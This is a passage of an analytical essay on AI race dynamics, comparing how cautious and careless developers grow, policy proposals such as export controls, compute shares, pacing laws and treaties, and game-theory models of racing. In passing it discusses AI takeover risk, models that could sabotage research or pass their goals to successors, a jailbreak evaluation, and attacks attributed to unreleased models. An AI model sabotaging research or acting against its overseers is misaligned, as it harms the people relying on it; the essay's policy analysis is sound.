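The same arithmetic suggests that the aligned side can look after people without giving up much. Suppose both sides' resources would grow by 30 percent a year if all income were reinvested. If people on the aligned side live on a fixed amount equal to 1 percent of their initial income, they end up only 1 percent poorer in the long run. If they instead consume 1 percent of their income every year, their resources grow 0.3 percentage points more slowly than the other side's, and their odds fall by about 6 percent over 20 years.

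People may want much more than survival, though. Christiano imagines that humans devote a tenth of their resources to influencing the future while the AI devotes everything. The AI's 1 percent of resources could then become almost 10 percent of the influence. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might reclaim by taxing savers. This holds if people set aside their tenth once and let it grow. If they consume nine tenths of their income every year, their resources grow by 3 percent a year and the AI's by 30 percent. With continuous compounding, people who started with 99 percent would hold about 31 percent after 20 years. The aligned side can therefore live well and keep most of its influence only if its consumption doesn't keep rising with its income.

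### Do leads fade or feed on themselves?

The calculation treats the growth gap as constant, but a lead can change it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economic blocs that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In four illustrative scenarios, the leader has the same initial advantage for six months, and the gap then develops over 20 years.

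In one scenario, rivals catch up quickly on technology and a shortage of hardware limits how much AI the leader can use, so the blocs return to parity. In another, better AI speeds up its own improvement and the leader pulls far ahead. In a third, incomes diverge similarly even though AI doesn't improve itself. Technology also spreads quickly in this scenario, which by itself would shrink the technology gap by about 20 percent a year. But the leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely, and better AI leads to wider use. This feedback outweighs the spread of technology. In the last scenario, the leader keeps a limited advantage throughout.

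These results suggest that we can infer little about how long a head start will last from its size unless we also know how quickly rivals can copy the leader and how strongly success leads to more success. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later, which favours giving a head start early. However, his model assumes that nobody loses control of AI and that AI can fully replace human labour. It is about rich and poor blocs, so we can't use it to judge whether an aligned leader would have a handicap that an unaligned one wouldn't.

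A lead could also grow even if everyone used the same methods. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by the research organisation Forethought, explains that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but that growth may keep accelerating after human-level AI arrives. The leading country, being further along, would then grow faster than the others and could eventually produce over 99 percent of the world's output, though Forethought thinks this would happen only if it tried hard.

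If a side's growth rate is proportional to its size, an aligned side with 60 percent of the resources might grow by 30 percent a year while a rival with 40 percent grows by 20 percent. That 10-point advantage would at first cancel a 10-point handicap from caution. A finite head start could then succeed because it would close the growth gap. But an unaligned project that got ahead would benefit from the same process, and the aligned side's caution would add to that project's advantage.

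If a lead doesn't close the growth gap, the aligned side needs the competition to end. Safety methods might become efficient enough that caution no longer slows anyone down, or all sides might run out of new resources to acquire. The majority might also use its power to stop unaligned rivals from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some such limits, at least on locust-like agents, but he worries that the necessary control could turn into tyranny or stagnation. A majority that wants to impose these limits has to do so before it loses its majority, which would take 20 years with a 10 percent growth gap and a starting share of 88 percent.

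## What proposals would shift resources toward safety?

Some proposals would strengthen careful developers relative to careless ones. Others would make every developer move resources from capability research to safety, or would slow all developers down.

| Proposal | Who gains | What moves | Who enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the lead of democracies | American and allied AI companies | Access to chips and to the outputs of American models | Export authorities and courts | China races harder, or the leaders don't use their lead for safety |
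| Fund an aligned project | One project | Money and top scientists | The funder | Money can't buy a method that nobody has found |
| Require a safety share in every frontier company | Safety researchers and outside customers | Compute | Auditors inside the companies | Companies publish useless work or find loopholes |
| Move resources once AI research crosses a danger threshold | Safety research, public defences and customers | Compute and staff | The US government | Officials recognise the danger too late |
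| Slow everyone by agreement | Safety research in general | Time | Regulators and, for treaties, other countries | Rivals refuse to join, or cheat |

### Widening the lead of democracies

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) lays out a plan to put democracies 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. The US and its allies already have far more chips than China. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which China's Huawei produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

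Chinese labs have stayed close anyway, and Anthropic blames two workarounds. One is smuggling American chips or renting them in data centres abroad. Renting is possible because export law covers chip sales but not remote access. The other is distillation, training a model on a rival's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs.

The plan is to close both routes. Export authorities would get larger budgets and new powers over remote access, and controls on chipmaking equipment would be tightened. Congress would make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and American companies would share information about them. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

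On safety, Anthropic argues that a close race tempts companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also points to weaker safeguards in China. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence that American companies did more to prevent misuse, but weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model that refuses malicious requests can still pursue goals nobody intended.

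A bigger problem is that the plan doesn't require American companies to spend the extra months on safety. They also compete with each other, and Amodei himself says they are rarely more than a few months apart. A company two years ahead of China but two months ahead of its nearest American rival can't slow down for a year without losing its lead. A national lead therefore helps safety only if the companies that share it agree to slow down, or the government makes them.

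The physicist Max Tegmark thinks that seeking such a lead is self-defeating. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that it virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners. He calls the result a suicide race because, if nobody can control the AI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it.

Tegmark's argument depends on AI reaching human level before anyone can control it, which he considers likely and Amodei considers avoidable. It is unclear how much export controls add to China's motivation, because Beijing started its major chip programmes years before the controls. The controls have not ruled out all cooperation either. Amodei welcomes steps that the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

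But the objection still has some merit, because Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while America restricts China's access to chips. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto Romero quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". If China sees the proposal this way, it has little reason to slow down AI development.

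A leader can also provoke rivals at home. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but he thinks it also helps Anthropic pull other companies towards better safety practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this influence isn't worth the acceleration if even the best company's practices are inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can also spread good practices.

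### Funding an aligned project

A funder could give money directly to a project that puts safety first. *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a 2022 essay, describes a hypothetical project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the world's top AI scientists. The project would start once scientists and officials agreed that some lab was about to build AGI and that the result would probably be catastrophic without a deliberate effort to make the AGI safe.

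The essay doubted that this would work at the time. Few top scientists took the problem seriously enough to join, and there was no rough plan for them to follow. Even 40 well-funded, highly motivated scientists might not have solved it in a few years, because conceptual research is hard to divide among many people.

According to a reader's comment on the essay, the original Manhattan Project had an easier task because its physicists had a solid theory of how a bomb would work and were missing two numbers, the amount of uranium-235 they needed and the rate at which they could separate it. They could divide the amount by the rate to calculate how long the work would take. Nobody can do a similar calculation for alignment.

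The shortage of motivated scientists has probably eased since 2022, given how many employees of AI companies signed July's open letter. The lack of a plan is harder to fix. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, so researchers now have much better material to study. A large project is therefore more promising than it was, but a funder would still need to work out what to buy with $100 billion.

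The project would also build AGI itself, so unless other developers stopped, the funder would be adding a competitor to the race. Smaller grants would support safety research without creating another developer. For example, IFP suggests that CAISI could sign contracts with AI companies to subsidise compute for their alignment teams.

### A safety share inside every company

A government could make every frontier company do more safety work, without favouring any of them. The AI Futures Project describes several ways to do this, the simplest being a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The project regards this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

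A longer-lasting rule would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. This would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

For the first developer in the opening example, safety compute would rise fivefold and capability compute would fall by 90 percent. Its takeoff would then last about 33 months instead of 18, according to Gan's formula. The AI Futures Project assumes that insights from the safety work would help capability as much as another 5 percent of compute, which would shorten the takeoff to about 28 months. The delay is modest for such a large cut because the formula has diminishing returns and compute keeps doubling.

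If the law requires companies to publish research, auditors don't have to distinguish safety research from capability research. For example, a company might find a way to make training more predictable, which might make its models both easier to control and cheaper to improve. An auditor enforcing a requirement to do safety research would have to judge the experiment's purpose, but an auditor enforcing a requirement to publish research would only have to check that the company published it. The company would also have little reason to cheat, because it would have to share the results with competitors.

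Some secrecy would remain, because companies could withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and safety researchers could ask auditors for further exemptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability progress was published. This should discourage cheating, but it gives companies no reason to do the safety research well, so a company could satisfy the rule with a large amount of low-effort, uninteresting work.

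The customer minimum has loopholes too. A company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. The company could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. It thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the rules, but would prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees.

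Instead of the 70 and 25 percent minimums, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. The effect depends on how quickly models are improving. If their usefulness to researchers doubles every two years, a nine-month-old model is about 77 percent as useful as a new one. If it doubles every three months, the older model is only an eighth as useful. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

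The nine-month rule would also delay the point at which a model can sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and an exemption for safety work would bring back the problem of distinguishing it from other AI research. One solution is to allow safety research only on the compute whose results the company publishes.

The AI Futures Project's ideal is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum. A company that found a safer method could then move faster, which a fixed compute share wouldn't allow.

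However, a government could abuse a system based on risk estimates. These estimates depend on judgement, so it would be hard to prove that an assessor had exaggerated the danger from a company the government disliked. Companies would also press assessors to report low risks. A fixed percentage is harder to abuse because it applies to every company, and an auditor who ignores a violation leaves evidence. A crude rule about compute may therefore be better than a precise rule about risk, at least until there are assessors whom both the government and the companies trust.

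It is also uncertain whether the US government could impose any of this soon. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation, but grants that some measures may need Congress. A commenter on the project's blog is more sceptical, arguing that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or limits on capability, and that the Supreme Court has recently read the president's emergency economic powers narrowly. If the commenter is right, most of these options would need a new law.

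### Waiting for a danger threshold

IFP proposes moving resources only when AI research becomes dangerous enough. The government would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to AI safety, to defences such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, or to serving customers and developing new applications.

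IFP doesn't think current automation justifies doing this yet. It wants CAISI to write guidelines first, with advice from AI companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, how much human oversight is needed, and how to divide resources between capability and safety. IFP asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

This approach is attractive because it imposes little burden if the danger never appears. People who make different predictions could also agree on it, since someone who thinks AI will never cross a threshold loses nothing by accepting that threshold. IFP adds that its measures shouldn't systematically disadvantage cautious companies or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

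The main danger is delay. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. IFP cites data in which the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, if officials took seven months to decide whether a company had crossed a threshold, its models could by then handle tasks twice as long.

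Crossing one of IFP's thresholds also wouldn't move resources automatically. It would only lead the government to consider acting, and IFP doesn't specify how strong the incentives should be. So a company can't know in advance what it would have to give up, and safety researchers can't count on receiving anything.

### A speed limit for frontier companies

In his September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators, coordination among democracies, and eventual agreements with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. In November he outlined a law to go with this plan.

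According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a proposed law would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

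The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. If each generation takes four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days could slow growth by at most a third to two fifths, compared with about a tenth for Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait.

So far, companies have acted mostly on their own. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. At the end of November, Amodei's proposed law was still an outline, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently was still a proposal. Punto Informatico expects the new Democratic majority in Congress to improve the prospects for legislation, but President Trump, who has rejected a slowdown, could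 veto it.

Voluntary restraint has clear limits in the meantime, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals a head start. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic kept releasing more powerful models after Amodei's September essay.

Freedom Bunker also reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He argues that regulating frontier companies, which have many lawyers, will let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Others suspect that Amodei's September essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement. This is weak evidence, but investors apparently didn't expect the speed limit to ruin the company.

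Incumbents would probably profit from some of these proposals. Limits on distillation protect their models from cheap imitation. If everyone slows down, a leading company can spend less on research and still stay ahead. Under the 70 percent customer minimum, the developer in the example above could use over 50 percent more compute for paying customers, while a new company with an excellent model but no customers would find it very hard to comply.

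This shows that incumbents shouldn't control the rules' details, but not that the rules are unnecessary, because a rule can enrich a company and also make a catastrophe less likely. A direct cap on capability compute would slow research without forcing newcomers to find customers. Published safety research would give newcomers results they couldn't afford to produce themselves.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. I think this is a serious gap. An agency that can block a model or extend a waiting period has more room for favouritism than one that checks compute shares. Public criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger but also slow the agency down.

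### Agreements between countries

The AI Futures Project estimates that national rules that slow AI development could gain America at most about a year if China didn't slow down too, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes such an agreement, which the group calls Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

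*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles of Plan A. Countries would forbid rapid takeoffs driven by automated research. They would publish what happens in the data centres that train frontier models, including the training methods. Companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. If the deal broke down, the countries would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it.

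Publication matters more here than in the domestic plan. If developers can all see each other's research, none gains much by racing to a secret discovery, and outsiders can look for dangerous practices. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model (Axios' *First look*).

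Plan A's stranger proposal is to let each country destroy the other's computing power by disabling its new chips. During a long slowdown, countries would accumulate chips that they weren't using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could use all of these chips at once and cause a very fast takeoff. If each country could disable the other's new chips, neither could gain by stockpiling them and then leaving the agreement. However, a false alarm or a stolen kill switch could destroy an enormous investment.

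Plan A also rejects the idea that safety requires a large lead. The AI Futures Project wants nobody to be far ahead, whereas Anthropic wants democracies to be far enough ahead to set the rules. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. That is a fair reason to publish the plan, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to be adopted.

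Some researchers think no head start would be enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so it hardly matters which developer builds one first. They estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Even a five-year pause might be too short to solve alignment.

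The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how hard alignment is. He hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Some companies also hope to automate alignment research, which would let them do more in that time. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

One proposal is for a coalition led by America and China to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers have had years of success with alignment. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train.

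Limits on training wouldn't be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better methods. Scher and colleagues expect this restriction to affect at most tens of thousands of people, because few others have the necessary skills.

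To enforce the limits, inspectors would track chips from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and coalition members could eventually take stronger action to disrupt their projects.

A government could misuse powers like these to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the alternative is worse because an aligned superintelligence could give a handful of people unrivalled power. Their comparison assumes that somebody succeeds at alignment, which they consider unlikely without a halt. If nobody succeeds, the argument for the treaty is that it would help prevent an AI takeover, and the new government powers are one of the treaty's drawbacks.

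The treaty could also fail slowly. If leaders came to suspect that another country had a secret project, they would have to choose between trusting the inspectors and building superintelligence themselves.

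## Does favouring one developer make a race safer?

Proposals to favour an aligned project depend on a guess about how its rivals will react. A careless developer that falls further behind might give up, or it might cut more corners to catch up. The favoured project might spend its advantage on safety or use it to extend its lead. Game theorists have modelled such races, and four of the models are especially relevant to head starts. Their results are theorems and simulations about hypothetical developers, so they can't be used to estimate how large the risk is, but they help to identify the facts that determine whether a head start makes things better or worse.

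### A race in which only the gap matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of building a successful AI and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't matter, because only the winner's AI gets built.

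Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and teams don't care who wins when e is 0.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If the teams know each other's abilities, the ablest team wins, and its choice is:

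winner's safety = gap / e

The winner is perfectly safe once the gap in ability between the top two teams is at least e.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance of a prize worth 1. If it accepts defeat, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

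In this model, a head start affects safety only by changing the gap between the teams. Suppose enmity is 1 and a funder wants to help a team that is 0.3 behind in ability. Without help, the winner's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. Adding 0.2 to the team's ability narrows the gap to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90 percent. Adding 0.5 puts the team 0.2 ahead, but the risk is 80 percent, still higher than without help. The help makes the race safer only if it exceeds 0.6, twice the original deficit. Giving 0.2 to the leading team instead would lower the risk to 50 percent.

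The number of teams and how much they know about each other also affect the risk. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only their own ability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's ability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's ability is public, this is because the best two teams are likely to be closer in ability. With these numbers, the average gap between them falls from 0.67 for two teams to 0.33 for five.

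As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is barely ahead gives up almost all of its safety to stay ahead, while one that doesn't know its position chooses a moderate level of safety.

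The conclusion that a funder should help the leader depends on the assumption that all teams care equally about safety. In this model, a team is careful because of its position in the race, not its values, so there is no aligned project to favour. If the team in second place were committed to safety whatever its position, helping it could make the race safer much sooner.

A funder could also reduce the enmity without changing the gap. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a rule under which developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and the developers regard a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By their formula, the effective enmity falls to 0.625. A leader with a gap of 0.3 then raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48 without anyone receiving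 a head start. The main difficulty is that the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

### Subsidising one developer's compute

Jensen and colleagues let developers buy ability, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as fixed. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a developer with three times its only rival's performance wins 75 percent of the time. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms everyone.

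A very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safer. As that developer's compute becomes almost free, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent. Its rivals can hardly compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and put its compute into safety. This holds for any single developer, whether or not it is more safety-conscious than the others.

Smaller subsidies are less reliable because a developer can use cheaper compute to improve performance as well as safety, which can make disaster more likely when the safety tax is high. Suppose safety and performance both scale with the square root of compute, and a developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster quadruples the compute it uses for each. If θ, which measures the safety tax, is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 93 percent. If θ is 2, it falls to about 82 percent. The developer can also change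 how it divides compute between safety and performance after receiving the subsidy, and so can its rivals. Jensen and colleagues found that when the tax isn't too low, safety falls at first as one developer's compute gets cheaper, and recovers only when the subsidy is large.

With a moderate subsidy, it matters who receives it. In the main examples, the recipient pays half the usual price, and the best choice depends on how the developers differ:

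- If one developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, subsidising the worried developer is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, it can be safer to subsidise the rival. If losers can cause disasters too, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that the worried developer is the better choice.
- If one developer thinks a disaster would cost it more, it is often better to subsidise the other one.
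- If one developer gets more performance from the same compute, helping it is better than helping its rival when the safety tax is high. When the tax is very high, no subsidy at all is better still.

Helping the developer that fears disaster less can make a race safer, because that developer is the more likely of the two to cut corners under pressure. A subsidy to its careful rival adds to that pressure, and the rival may be unable to make up for the extra danger. Subsidising the less careful developer instead relieves the pressure, while the careful one continues to behave fairly well without help. But when Jensen and colleagues made safety spending ten times as productive and halved the productivity of performance spending, helping the careful developer became the better choice at high safety taxes.

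These results are less certain than those of Armstrong and colleagues, because nobody has proved them. The equations were too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values, and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried.

They also assume that every developer wants to win, and values safety only because a disaster would destroy the prize and harm the developer. Jensen and colleagues point out that a developer who cared only about safety would behave differently. An aligned project is somewhere between these two. The warnings about modest subsidies therefore apply most strongly to a company slightly more cautious than its competitors, and less to one that would put the extra compute into safety whatever its rivals did.

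### Fewer developers or richer ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

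In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm should expect to lose from achieving AGI, yet the race continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $50 billion, and otherwise earns its maker $10 billion. A firm that builds it first would lose $8 billion on average, but it would lose $15 billion on average if an equally careless rival built it first. Each firm is therefore better off racing than dropping out, although they would all be better off if nobody raced.

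Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, AGI becomes safer because the firms put enough of the extra resources into safety, while above it AGI becomes more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. In this model, subsidising a crowded industry would be a mistake even if every firm promised to spend some of the money on safety.

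Favouring one careful firm is different from enriching all of them, and the result about commitments is more relevant here. If one firm can convince the others that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down as well. A public project that puts safety before speed can have a similar effect.

This is compatible with Jensen and colleagues' finding that rivals can cut corners when a careful developer gets help. A subsidy threatens rivals because it lets its recipient go faster, whereas a commitment to go slowly makes the recipient less of a threat. It would make sense to offer a developer cheap compute only if it commits to a level of safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying such contracts, which would work only if the commitment were believable.

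Treating a race as a one-time choice also leaves out much of what happens in practice. Companies release new models every few months, watch each other and change their plans. A developer that slows down this year can speed up again next year if its rivals don't follow.

### When can companies pace themselves?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for these reactions. In its model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full racing. A safety threshold advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, there is a constant or rising hazard of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

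Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate a and shrinks with its rival's at rate b. Neither firm does safety research in the model, so each can only wait for the threshold to rise to its capability.

Suppose the unit of time is a year, g is 0.5, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3. If both firms race, each gains one unit of capability a year and its profits grow at a rate of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If both pace themselves at the speed of safety, they gain half a unit and profits grow at a rate of 0.1. So racing adds 0.1 to the growth rate, and a constant hazard of 0.1 a year cancels that gain exactly. (A hazard of 0.1 a year means a chance of disaster of about 9.5 percent within a year.) In general, joint pacing is at least as profitable as joint racing when:

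hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (a − b)

In this example, profit-seeking firms will race if the hazard is below 0.1, even though they know about the danger. If it is higher, both would prefer to pace together, but they may not manage it. A firm that slows down alone gives up half a unit of capability a year, which reduces its profit growth by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A leader facing a rival that always races therefore slows down only if the hazard is above 0.25, or (1 − g) × a. If both firms slow down, each gets back 0.15 of that loss because its rival is weaker too, which leaves a net loss of 0.1.

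Between 0.1 and 0.25, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Two firms with the same profits and the same danger could race or pace, depending on what each expects from the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a leader slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced all along. That is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit, but an aligned project might well accept such a small loss.

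*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes, much more pessimistically, that even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. In that model, whoever deploys AGI first exposes everyone to the same risk. If a company's rival will deploy anyway, waiting doesn't protect the company, so it may as well compete for the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back because slowing down reduces the danger and a rival may respond by slowing down too. Whether restraint is possible therefore depends on whether rivals would reciprocate, which a large hazard alone doesn't guarantee.

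In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the hazard rises with the distance above the safety threshold, the leader may race to a chosen distance and then pause until its rival or the threshold catches up. With a constant hazard, it has no reason to delay, so it either slows down at once or races forever. A leader already far above the threshold also races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

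Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two critical hazards in the example fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. A firm that paces then falls behind a racing rival more slowly, so it has less to lose. A funder could therefore make the race safer by paying for safety research that every developer can use, without choosing a winner. (This ignores the possibility, central to Gan's model, that a lab does more safety research itself.)

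### Long leads and hidden models

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader advances only as fast as safety does, while the follower races until it catches up. Both then advance at the speed of safety. If safety progresses at half the speed of racing (g = 0.5), a follower that starts six months behind catches up in a year.

This creates a problem for large head starts, because a leader far ahead has to wait a long time for its rival to draw level, and its position weakens throughout. In the example, its profits shrink by about 5 percent a year during the wait, then grow by about 10 percent a year. If the lead is long enough, the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the danger.

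Firms may also be able to hide their progress, because rivals may see only released models. If there is a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it, a firm that has agreed to pace can secretly race for the whole lag before anyone notices. With g at 0.5, an eight-month lag gives it a four-month lead, and a longer lag gives it a larger one. Its rival will then start racing too, but can't catch up while both move at full speed.

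The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to both problems, using the same invented numbers, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.3 a year. The leader in the middle column starts at the safety threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lead at which the leader slows down | Longest release lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | None |
| 0.12 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 11 months | 22 months |
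| 0.20 | 26 months | 55 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any | Any |

The exact numbers depend on invented profit rates, so the pattern is more informative. A lead or lag of a few months is enough to stop the firms from pacing when the hazard is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile, but neither matters when the hazard is large enough for a leader to slow down alone. The firms also have to judge the hazard correctly, because a firm that thinks it is 0.12 behaves like the one in the second row even if the true figure is 0.25.

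Hidden models are probably a bigger problem than they appear in the table. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model creates no danger until its release, but the July attacks by OpenAI's unreleased models show otherwise. A company that races in secret can therefore increase the hazard before its rivals have any reason to react.

One remedy is to reveal internal progress before release, which would shorten or remove the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could do this. The evaluators would have to share enough of what they learned for rivals to know whether a company was still pacing, since a confidential report to the company wouldn't reassure anyone else.

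Restraint can also be dangerous when rivals can't see it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can stop developing for good, and the risk disappears once all of them have stopped. If it takes time to see that a rival has stopped, firms push the technology further than they would with perfect information, and the risk of ruin rises. So an aligned project that pauses should make the pause easy to verify.

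### Small, large and concealed advantages

A small advantage is hardest to defend if the aligned project is behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it makes the leader less careful by narrowing the gap. In Jensen and colleagues' model, it can increase performance without adding enough safety. A narrow gap is especially dangerous between enemies. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *International Races for Risky Technologies*, find that a highly hostile country close behind the leader is willing to cut corners for a chance to get ahead, while a weaker or less hostile one holds back. A small advantage is safer if the aligned project already leads, because it widens the gap.

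A government that wants to help an aligned project in second place therefore has an awkward choice between giving it enough to take a clear lead, which may be very expensive, and funding safety research instead to avoid adding to the competition. A compromise between the two could be worse than either.

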